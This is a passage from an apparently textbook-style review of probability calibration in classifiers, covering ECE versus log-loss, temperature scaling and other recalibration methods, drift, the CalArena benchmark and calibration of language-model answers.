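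Log-loss ranked the classifiers differently before and after recalibration. Random forests, bagged trees (both average many decision trees) and neural networks had the best probabilities at first. After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines were best. Boosted trees had therefore already separated the classes well, and much of their original log-loss was calibration error. For recalibration, Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve, did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 held-out cases, and isotonic regression did at least as well with more.

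For each problem, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted the one with the best calibration before or after recalibration, so the diagrams show the networks at their best. The log-loss comparison is fairer because they chose each model on 1,000 held-out cases and scored it on the separate test set.

### LeNet and ResNet on the same images

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks then in use were no longer well calibrated. Their best-known comparison tests LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. ResNet, a 2016 design, has shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. LeNet had an ECE of 4.85 percent and ResNet 16.53 percent. ResNet's mean confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy.

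They recorded all three measures for these networks and three others: a ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training; a Wide ResNet, which has fewer but wider layers; and a DenseNet, which connects each layer to many later ones.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | Layers | Test error | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 44.9% | 0.049 | 1.66 |
| ResNet | 110 | 27.8% | 0.165 | 1.50 |
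| ResNet, stochastic depth | 110 | 24.9% | 0.127 | 1.12 |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 28.0% | 0.150 | 1.34 |
| DenseNet | 40 | 26.5% | 0.104 | 1.01 |

Each measure ranks the five networks differently. The ResNet with stochastic depth has the lowest error, LeNet the lowest ECE and DenseNet the lowest log-loss. Sampling noise can't explain the differences in ECE, because with 10,000 test images and fifteen bins, a calibrated network with LeNet's accuracy would have an average binned ECE of at most about 0.015.

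ResNet has a lower log-loss than LeNet, despite LeNet's low ECE, because it separates the classes much better, which more than makes up for its overconfidence. Fitting a single temperature lowered ResNet's log-loss by 0.45, nearly a third, to 1.04. It lowered LeNet's by only 0.01, to 1.66.

Comparing ECEs across networks with very different accuracies can mislead in another way. If a classifier is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so

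$$\text{ECE}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}\ \le\ 1-\text{accuracy}=\text{Err}.$$

On CIFAR-10, LeNet had an ECE of 0.030 and an error rate of 15.6 percent, while ResNet had an ECE of 0.046 and an error rate of 6.2 percent. Although their ECEs were similar, ResNet's was about three quarters of the limit set by its error rate, and LeNet's was about a fifth. This limit also explains why Guo and colleagues measured an ECE below 0.01 for a network that reads house numbers, since its 2 percent error rate left little room for overconfidence.

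Most of the other networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. They included recurrent networks that classified film reviews and simple averaging networks that classified news articles, so miscalibration was not limited to images or to one design.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

LeNet and ResNet differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause, so Guo and colleagues varied four features separately. Two of these were batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights as in penalised logistic regression.

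| Change | Network | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | Tended to fall | Rose substantially |
| More filters per layer | ResNet with 14 layers | Tended to fall | Rose substantially |
| Batch normalisation added | Convolutional network with 6 layers | Fell slightly | Rose |
| More weight decay | ResNet with 110 layers | Fell, then rose | Kept falling well after error was lowest |

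The effect of batch normalisation did not depend on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The weight decay that gave the best accuracy differed from the one that gave the best calibration, as in the solvable models of logistic regression. ECE rose slightly at the strongest weight decay, and Guo and colleagues suspect this is because such a strong penalty interferes with training.

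Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", which is too modest about the individual experiments, where they changed one feature of a network and measured the result. The caution is appropriate for the broader claim that these features explain why networks in 2017 were worse calibrated than those in 2005, because the data also differed. The 2005 networks were trained on two-class problems with a few thousand training cases, while Guo and colleagues mostly used images with 10 to 1,000 classes. LeNet's result on the same images suggests that the difference in data is not the whole explanation.

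### Why log-loss can rise while error falls

Guo and colleagues also followed the 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth through training on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both test error and test log-loss immediately dropped. Test log-loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29 to 27 percent.

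The explanation starts with the training cases. If $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $y$ is the true class, the log-loss of one case is

$$-\ln p(y)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-(z_y-z_k)}\Big).$$

When the network classifies the case correctly, $z_y$ is the highest score and every difference $z_y-z_k$ is positive. Multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 makes every term in the sum smaller, so the loss falls. A network that already classifies all its training cases correctly can therefore still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, without changing any of its decisions.

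Some predictions on new cases are wrong, and larger scores increase the log-loss on those. Suppose a two-class network is right on all training cases and 90 percent of test cases, and its two scores always differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953. Doubling the scores raises the confidence to 0.998.

| | Before doubling | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Training log-loss | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Test log-loss | 0.349 | 0.602 |
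| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Test ECE | 0.053 | 0.098 |

The confidence of 0.998 is nearly right for the training data, where the network makes no mistakes, but too high for new data, where accuracy is lower. Larger networks fit their training data more easily, so they can lower the training loss further by raising their confidence. Weight decay limits this by penalising the large weights that produce large scores, which fits the finding that more weight decay improves calibration. Guo and colleagues could not pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the probabilities.

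Larger scores alone do not change the test error, so they do not explain why it fell from 29 to 27 percent. The network must also have improved the order of its scores, becoming better at separating the classes. Guo and colleagues found that the best temperature for a network on CIFAR-100 rose throughout training, as we would expect if growing overconfidence kept this improvement from showing in the log-loss.

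### Calibration and refinement reach their minima at different epochs

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error separately during training. After every epoch, they fitted a temperature on validation data. They used the log-loss after scaling to estimate refinement error and the reduction in log-loss from scaling to estimate calibration error. The calibration estimate omits any miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct.

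In a ResNet with 18 layers trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs. Write $K(t)$ for the calibration error at epoch $t$ and $R(t)$ for the refinement error. Log-loss is their sum, so treating $t$ as continuous, its lowest point $t^*$ satisfies

$$K'(t^*)+R'(t^*)=0.$$

When log-loss is at its minimum, either calibration error and refinement error have both stopped changing, or one is rising as fast as the other is falling. In a network trained by Berta and colleagues, refinement error was still falling at the epoch with the lowest log-loss while calibration error was rising, so that epoch was the best for neither. They trained this network without weight decay, which exaggerates the effect.

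The result matters for early stopping, the common practice of keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation log-loss. Berta and colleagues propose instead keeping the network whose log-loss is lowest after temperature scaling. Since scaling can correct calibration at the end, there is no reason to sacrifice refinement for calibration during training.

They compared the two rules on an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet, this time with weight decay. They trained each network ten times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. The table gives the average test results, all after temperature scaling. "Log-loss rule" means stopping at the lowest validation log-loss, and "refinement rule" means stopping at the lowest validation log-loss measured after temperature scaling.

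| Data and network | Error: log-loss rule | Error: refinement rule | Log-loss: log-loss rule | Log-loss: refinement rule | ECE: log-loss rule | ECE: refinement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 26.8% | 27.0% | 1.015 | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
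| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 21.6% | 21.5% | 0.798 | 0.771 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Stopping on refinement lowered the log-loss by about 3 percent on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in error. On CIFAR-10 it reduced errors by about a tenth, but the improvement in log-loss was within the uncertainty of the ten runs. On SVHN it made hardly any difference. The comparison is well controlled because both stopping rules selected epochs from the same training runs.

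ECE would have been a poor guide to these gains. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a calibrated classifier with 95 percent accuracy could have an average ECE of up to 0.007 from noise alone when ECE is computed with fifteen bins. The two CIFAR-10 networks clearly differ in test error, but their ECEs of 0.006 and 0.007 therefore don't show which is better calibrated.

Validation accuracy, which also ignores the size of the scores, was a simpler but less reliable stopping criterion than refinement. Stopping on it worked about as well on CIFAR-10, but achieved only part of the gain on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it gave log-losses of 0.124 and 0.112, worse than stopping on log-loss itself. Accuracy does not measure how well a network separates its safer predictions from its riskier ones.

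Berta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 196 tabular data sets with two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing the epoch and other training settings by refinement gave a lower log-loss than choosing them by log-loss. It often gave better accuracy too. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to favour either rule. With 10,000 cases, the validation set had 1,600, and fitting a temperature to many fewer than that after every epoch risks choosing an epoch by chance.

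The usual rule also stopped training too early for accuracy. With default settings, log-loss reached its minimum first on average, log-loss after scaling reached its own minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. One would expect this order if rising overconfidence stops log-loss from falling while the network is still learning to separate the classes.

### Later image models did not follow the trend

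Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on ImageNet with families of models published up to 2021. Three families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017, even before recalibration:

- Vision Transformer (ViT) uses a design first developed for language, which relates all parts of an image to one another.
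- MLP-Mixer uses only simple fully connected layers.
- BiT is a ResNet trained first on a very large collection of images and then on ImageNet.

CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, was also well calibrated for its accuracy, although it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Older ResNets first trained on unlabelled images or social media hashtags were worse calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy.

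The trend with size held within most model families. In one comparison of two ViT models, the larger had an error of 11.8 percent and an ECE of 0.017, and the smaller had an error of 19.4 percent and an ECE of 0.010. With 40,000 test images in 100 bins, noise could account for a large part of either ECE. But noise adds more to the ECE of a less accurate model, so it cannot explain why the larger model had the higher ECE.

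Noise in ECE estimates can reverse comparisons between models. After temperature scaling, ECE and error were almost linearly related across a set of BiT models, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models had higher or lower ECEs. Adding bins raises the estimates most for inaccurate models. Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at ECE and error together, because the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the choice of bins.

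They also varied the amount of pretraining, the first stage of training on a large separate collection of images. Using more pretraining images for the same number of training steps had no consistent effect on calibration. Pretraining for longer on the same collection lowered error and slightly raised ECE. For one large BiT model, the error fell from 23.2 to 17.6 percent and the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. Neither change made BiT as well calibrated as ViT at the same accuracy.

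These experiments make pretraining an unlikely explanation for the differences between families, but they do not show that the architecture is responsible. Minderer and colleagues suspect it is, because the two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, which detect the same local patterns across an image. But the families also differ in their training procedures, and the study did not include a ViT and a BiT trained under otherwise identical conditions.

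Log-loss was so closely related to test error that Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line between the two and compared the families by their residuals. The resulting ranking was much the same as the ranking by ECE. This supports the ECE results, although the residuals include differences in refinement as well as calibration.

Differences in accuracy usually mattered more than differences in calibration to users who could decline uncertain predictions. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one with an error 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a penalty to each mistake and to each declined prediction. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every ratio of penalties they tried, as long as the user declined no more than about 70 percent of predictions. This fits the bound on decision penalties, because when the ECE is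 so small, better calibration can reduce the penalty only slightly.

### When test data drift away from training data

All these results depend on the test cases resembling the training cases. For *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images deliberately altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. For every method they tried, accuracy fell and ECE rose as the alterations became stronger.

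ECE rises because confidence falls less than accuracy. Suppose a calibrated network has an accuracy and mean confidence of 0.90 on clean images. If blurring lowers its accuracy to 0.70 but its mean confidence only to 0.80, its ECE on the blurred images must be at least 0.10.

Temperature scaling corrects the average confidence for one kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave a low ECE on clean or slightly altered images, but the ECE rose significantly as the alterations grew. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, performed best on strongly altered images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the original, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

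Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks helps because the networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.35, the average is 0.65. A single temperature is the same for every image, so it cannot adjust for disagreement on particular images.

Some of these differences did not show up in test error. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, all methods lost accuracy at similar rates, but their Brier scores differed clearly. Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions over them, had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. This success did not carry over to larger problems, where Ovadia and colleagues found the method hard to train.

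Temperature scaling failed even more clearly on a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements. When some of the categorical inputs were replaced at random, to imitate categories that change over time, the scaled network had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one. A correction fitted on old data can therefore make predictions worse on new data, and a good ECE on a validation set does not guarantee good calibration on data collected later.

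Minderer and colleagues repeated the tests on altered ImageNet images with the later families. Calibration again worsened, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. Larger models, which had been slightly worse calibrated on clean images, were mostly better calibrated on strongly altered ones. The families that were best calibrated on ImageNet also tended to be best calibrated on other collections, including drawings and sculptures of the same objects.

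That seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to altered data, but the two groups compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of obtaining probabilities from similar networks, including temperature scaling, which is fitted to the ordinary data. Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks, and the differences between families remained after they scaled every model in the same way.

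A falling ECE under drift can be misleading. In the later study, the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on clean images. Degrading the images pushed it towards overconfidence, which at first offset its underconfidence and lowered its ECE. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which replaces certain training labels with slightly less certain ones, for example by giving 0.9 to the true class and spreading the remaining 0.1 over all classes.

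Minderer and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Without recalibration, networks trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how strongly the images were altered. After temperature scaling on unaltered images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of alteration. Smoothing had mainly lowered the average confidence, which a fitted temperature can do more precisely.

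Drift can also introduce inputs that belong to none of the classes. When Ovadia and colleagues gave their digit classifiers pictures from a different collection, most methods still made very confident predictions. Log-loss and calibration are undefined for such inputs because the true class is not among the options. Researchers can check only whether confidence falls, and in this experiment a low ECE on digits did not ensure that it would.

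## Experiments that adjust probabilities after training

Two trained networks usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their scores differ. Recalibration experiments avoid this problem. The analyst freezes a trained classifier, fits a function to its probabilities on held-out data, and scores the same test cases before and after applying the function. Any change in test error, log-loss or ECE then comes from that function. In such experiments, one adjustment lowers a network's ECE without changing its decisions, while another lowers ECE but more than doubles the test error.

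### Why recalibration cannot lower refinement error

A recalibration function takes only the classifier's prediction as input. Cases that shared a prediction before still share one afterwards, so the function can merge groups of cases but never split them. Suppose it merges two groups of equal size with class frequencies $c_1$ and $c_2$. Entropy is a concave function, so

$$H\left(\tfrac12c_1+\tfrac12c_2\right)\ \ge\ \tfrac12H(c_1)+\tfrac12H(c_2).$$

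The left side is the merged group's refinement error under log-loss, and the right side is the refinement error before merging. For example, merging classifier A's two confidences gives classifier C, which has a higher refinement error. A strictly increasing function such as temperature scaling merges no confidences, and Berta and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that it leaves refinement error unchanged.

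Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, build their main criterion on this fact. They call the fall in a proper loss the post-hoc improvement. For a classifier $f$ and a recalibration function $g$ it equals

$$\Phi(g)=\mathbb E[\text{loss of }f]-\mathbb E[\text{loss of }g\circ f]=\text{fall in calibration error}-\text{rise in refinement error}.$$

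Since the last term is never negative, expected loss can improve only through better calibration. When a method calibrates by discarding information, expected loss also includes a penalty for the information lost.

### Which methods can change the predicted class

With two classes, let $s$ be the log odds of the predicted probability. Platt scaling replaces $s$ with $as+b$, and temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$ and a positive $a$. The shift $b$ can change the predicted class. For example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.52. The cases stay in the same order, so refinement error does not change, though test error may.

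Histogram binning and isotonic regression estimate probabilities from observed frequencies instead of a formula. Both produce step functions, which give every prediction on a step the same probability. For more than two classes, analysts usually fit a separate function for each class against the rest and then divide the results by their sum. Using separate functions can change how the classes are ranked.

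Vector and matrix scaling extend Platt scaling to many classes. Both act on the list of raw scores $z$:

| Method | What it does | Fitted numbers for $K$ classes | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Replaces each prediction by the frequency in its bin | One per bin and class | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Fits a non-decreasing step function | Depends on the data | Yes |
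| Temperature scaling | Divides all scores by $T$ | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | Replaces $z_k$ by $a_kz_k+b_k$ | $2K$ | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | Replaces $z$ by $Wz+b$ | $K^2+K$ | Yes |

### What temperature scaling does to a prediction

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes a predicted class. If the highest score must stay highest for every possible $z$, then $W$ and $b$ must have the form

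$$W=\beta I+\mathbf 1\alpha^\top,\qquad b=\gamma\mathbf 1,\qquad\beta>0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The terms with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ add the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. Only multiplication by $\beta=1/T$ remains. A more flexible method that keeps every decision therefore has to be nonlinear. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original probabilities, the scaled ones and a uniform distribution, is one such method.

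Fitting the temperature is easy because the held-out log-loss is convex in $\beta$. At the minimum,

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln p_\beta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nH\big(p_\beta(\cdot\mid x_i)\big).$$

At the best temperature, the observed log-loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the log-loss we would expect if the scaled probabilities were correct. The rescaled classifier B meets this condition but is still underconfident on half of the cases and overconfident on the other half, because the condition constrains only an average.

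Fitting the temperature $T$ can fail when the held-out set is small. If the classifier makes no mistakes on that set, the log-loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. A classifier with 98 percent accuracy has a 13 percent chance of classifying 100 held-out cases without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at or above 1, or adding a little regularisation.

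Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a prediction, unless its classes are already tied. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the scaled prediction is the closest to the original in KL divergence, so the change is minimal, though not necessarily correct. Temperature scaling can make the overall class shares more uneven. If a classifier gives the positive class 0.999 on half the cases and 0.2 on the rest, its average prediction is 0.60. A temperature of 2 moves both predictions towards one half, to 0.969 and 0.333, but the average rises to 0.65.

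According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox fitted the same multiplier in 1958 to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated, and medical researchers still use versions of his test.

### Recalibrating the networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues applied these methods to 19 combinations of dataset and network. The results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 show how differently the measures can change. BBQ in the table is the Bayesian binning method of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, which averages over many ways of choosing the bins.

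| Recalibration | Test error | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 27.83% | 1.26% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 27.82% | 1.32% | 1.049 |
| Histogram binning | 34.78% | 2.66% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | 28.41% | 4.99% | 1.207 |
| BBQ | 28.56% | 5.46% | 1.547 |
| Matrix scaling | 38.77% | 25.49% | 2.564 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, reduced the ECE by more than 90% without changing any predicted class. Vector scaling fitted 200 parameters but reached nearly the same solution, because its multipliers were almost equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

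Matrix scaling overfitted with 100 classes because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to only 5,000 held-out images. It did well on CIFAR-10, where it needs only 110 parameters, and gave the 110-layer ResNet its lowest log-loss on that data set.

Histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression but a clearly higher test error and log-loss. BBQ cut the ECE by two thirds but raised the log-loss. Across the whole experiment, one of these three methods had the lowest ECE in six of the 19 combinations, but none of them had the lowest log-loss in any. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered a DenseNet's ECE from 6.28 to 4.52 percent but raised its test error from 22.6 to 48.3 percent and its log-loss from 0.93 to 1.47.

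Temperature scaling was the best method overall for image networks by both ECE and log-loss, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the measure.

### A constant confidence with the lowest ECE

A method with no practical value can beat all of these on ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* describes mean replacement, which keeps every predicted class but sets every confidence to the accuracy measured on held-out data and splits the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The experiment used a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, with 10,000 images for fitting and 40,000 for testing.

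| Recalibration | Test error | ECE | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.9% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 18.0% | 5.06% | Infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 16.2% | 4.53% | Infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 14.9% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Someone who read only the first two columns would choose mean replacement. Its SmoothECE, which is computed without bins, is also 0.18 percent, so a better estimator of calibration error would not prevent this mistake, which comes from what the two columns leave out.

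The log-loss of 1.447 is easy to reproduce. On the 85.1 percent of images that the network gets right, the loss is $-\ln 0.851 = 0.16$. On the others, the true class receives a probability of $0.149/999$, or about 0.00015, so the loss is 8.8. The weighted average is 1.45. When the original network was wrong, it at least put the true class near the top. Mean replacement discards that information, along with all differences in confidence.

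The paper points out that several influential studies of calibration reported only accuracy and variants of ECE. These measures could not have exposed the flaw in a method like mean replacement. The paper does not dispute the studies' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

### CalArena

Nineteen combinations, or one network, are too few to determine which method an analyst should use. Berta and colleagues assembled 1,791 dataset-model pairs for CalArena, which they released in May 2026. Each pair includes stored predictions on a validation set, which is used to fit the recalibration function, and on a test set. Most pairs are tabular, with 1,352 using classical models such as random forests and boosted trees, and 398 using newer neural networks and foundation models for tables. The other 41 are image classifiers, eight of them on ImageNet.

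They compared 19 methods for two classes and 19 for more. The two-class list covers binning, isotonic regression and its relatives, logistic formulas, splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), a kernel method and boosted trees. Two of the logistic formulas add a third number to Platt scaling:

$$\text{quadratic: }\ \gamma s^2+as+b,\qquad\qquad \text{beta: }\ a\ln f-b\ln(1-f)+c.$$

Each formula gives the new log odds. The squared term arises when the scores of the two classes are normal with different variances. It disappears when the variances are equal, as in the solvable model where a single temperature is enough.

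The main result is each method's win rate, based on post-hoc improvement in the Brier score. For each pair, the win rate is the share of competing methods that the method beats, and the ranking uses the average over pairs. The competitors include the unadjusted classifier.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Best by win rate | Highest win rate | Win rate without recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, classical tabular | 832 | Spline, quadratic, beta | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
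| Two classes, newer tabular | 314 | Spline, quadratic, beta | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Two classes, images | 13 | Platt scaling | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 |
| More classes, classical tabular | 520 | Structured matrix scaling | Close to 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| More classes, images | 20 | Structured matrix scaling | Close to 0.95 | Below 0.2 |

Recalibration clearly helps image networks. In the multiclass image benchmark, the best method lowered the Brier score by 0.052 on average. For classical two-class models on tabular data, the best average gain was 0.0036, with a margin of error of 0.0039, so an analyst could reasonably skip recalibration. On the 84 multiclass pairs with newer tabular models, the largest gain was only 0.0003.

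Quadratic scaling came first on average over the three two-class benchmarks, followed by Platt scaling and beta calibration. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first. It fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but penalises them according to the number of classes and held-out cases. Matrix scaling without suitable penalties did poorly, worsening the Brier score by 0.10 on the image benchmark, so the penalties matter more than the number of parameters.

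On ImageNet, full matrix methods would need about a million parameters and were too slow to run. Ensemble temperature scaling performed best there, with a win rate of almost 1. Fitting each class against the rest worked well with three classes but fell behind other methods as the number of classes grew.

Berta and colleagues had themselves proposed quadratic scaling and both structured methods, which did so well here, but they published the predictions and code so that others can check the results. Every method ran with fixed settings, and some might improve with tuning. The image benchmarks are small, with 13 two-class pairs from only three data sets. CalArena contains no language models, so its rankings may not apply to them.

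### How binning methods rank well on ECE

CalArena also recorded the change in ECE with 15 bins. In both large two-class benchmarks, the same five methods ranked highest on this measure: two forms of histogram binning, BBQ, isotonic regression, and Platt scaling followed by binning. All five produce step functions. They ranked between 10th and last of 20 methods by improvement in Brier score.

Histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin is the extreme case. Positive numbers in the table are improvements:

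| Benchmark | ECE (rank) | Brier score (rank) | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, classical tabular | +0.024 (1st of 20) | −0.004 (20th) | −0.6 |
| Two classes, newer tabular | +0.013 (3rd of 20) | −0.003 (20th) | −0.2 |
| Two classes, images | +0.024 (15th of 20) | +0.026 (14th) | +0.7 |
| More classes, images | +0.067 (11th of 20) | −0.051 (19th) | −10.9 |
| ImageNet | +0.028 (5th of 10) | −0.651 (10th) | −73.7 |

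The ImageNet collapse follows from the way the method bins images. It uses ten bins for each of the 1,000 classes. A class's top bin holds a tenth of all images, but only about a thousandth of the images belong to the class, so the class's frequency in that bin cannot exceed about 1 percent. An average image falls into the top bins of 100 classes, and small differences between their frequencies determine which class is predicted. The resulting predictions are mostly wrong, but their confidence is also very low, so confidence matches accuracy more closely and the ECE improves.

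The small losses on tabular data have a different cause. The method's ten bins merge predictions that the classifier had correctly distinguished, which raises refinement error. ECE doesn't measure this increase. It also makes the method look better than it is, because ten possible outputs can occupy at most ten of the 15 bins used to compute ECE, and fewer occupied bins mean less of the sampling noise that raises binned ECE.

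The Kuiper metric, which doesn't use bins, supports this explanation. It adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions, in order of prediction, and measures the range of the running total. On the classical two-class benchmark, all five step-function methods had slightly worse average Kuiper scores than the unadjusted classifiers. The margins of error are wide, so this doesn't prove that binning harmed calibration, but it gives reason to doubt that the methods' top places on ECE reflect better calibration.

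### Should ECE rank recalibration methods?

In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue that calibration metrics should play no part in judging a finished classifier. If one system has the lower ECE and another the lower error rate, those two metrics can't determine which to choose, but an expected proper loss can. They simulated a calibrated classifier on a hard problem and an overconfident one on an easier problem. The two had the same log-loss, but the overconfident classifier had the better Brier score, so a user who cared about that score would have no reason to prefer the calibrated one.

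They do see a use for calibration metrics during development, to find out whether a system needs recalibrating. For this they propose calibration loss, which is how much a proper loss falls after recalibration, with the recalibration function fitted on data outside the test cases. It is the same quantity as post-hoc improvement, but used to judge the classifier instead of the recalibration method.

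The measured calibration loss depends on the recalibration function. In a ten-class simulation, Ferrer and Ramos gave a classifier the wrong overall class frequencies. Temperature scaling didn't reveal how serious the problem was, because a single multiplier can't correct it. A version that also adds a shift for each class did reveal it. With 400 two-class cases, cross-validated histogram binning made already calibrated predictions worse, which produced a negative calibration loss.

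ECE is still useful after recalibration because post-hoc improvement is a difference and does not show how much calibration error is left. An improvement of 0.003 might be all that was possible or only a small part of it. ECE estimates the remaining error in units of probability, and its positive-class version bounds how much a user can lose by taking two-class predictions literally. Berta and colleagues report the change in ECE as a diagnostic but do not rank methods by it, because binned ECE favours binning methods and ignores refinement error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* recommends always reporting a proper loss alongside a calibration error.

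That loss has to cover all the classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is always wrong, with a confidence of 0.002 each time. Its Brier score would be 0.000004, almost perfect, if computed only on whether the predicted class was right, but close to 1 if computed over all the classes.

The evidence favours ranking by a proper loss, since ECE gave good scores to both mean replacement and the ruined ImageNet classifiers. It doesn't settle which proper loss to use, and that choice can matter as much as the choice between a proper loss and ECE. Centred isotonic regression, which joins the steps of isotonic regression with straight lines, ranked 5th by Brier score on the classical two-class benchmark and 19th by log-loss. It improved the Brier score by 0.003 and worsened log-loss by 0.16. Isotonic methods output exactly 0 or 1 where all the held-out cases at one end of the score range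 belong to the same class, and a single exception in the test data then raises log-loss sharply. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because log-loss can be infinite. Ferrer and Ramos prefer log-loss for high-stakes uses, where users most need to know if a classifier gave zero probability to something that happened.

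## Confidence and correctness in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so it is a probabilistic classifier with a very large number of classes. Someone who asks it a question, however, wants to know whether the answer is right. Before computing an ECE, an analyst therefore has to decide which outputs count as the same answer and which number to use as the confidence.

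### Log-loss per token and log-loss over answers

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to minimise log-loss per token. The result is called a base model. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the reply's log-loss is the sum of its tokens' log-losses.

Suppose a base model is asked for the capital of France and gives the reply "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1. If the reference reply is "Paris", the log-loss over replies is $-\ln0.4=0.916$. But the first three replies mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning, which gives the answer Paris a probability of 0.9 and a log-loss of 0.105.

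The difference is the loss on phrasing. If the reply $z$ has the meaning $k$, and $\pi(k)$ is the total probability of that meaning, then

$$-\ln p(z)=\underbrace{-\ln\pi(k)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{-\ln p(z\mid k)}_{\text{phrasing}}.$$

In the example, phrasing accounts for 0.811 of the log-loss of 0.916. A model can lower its log-loss by learning how people phrase their replies, without learning any more capitals.

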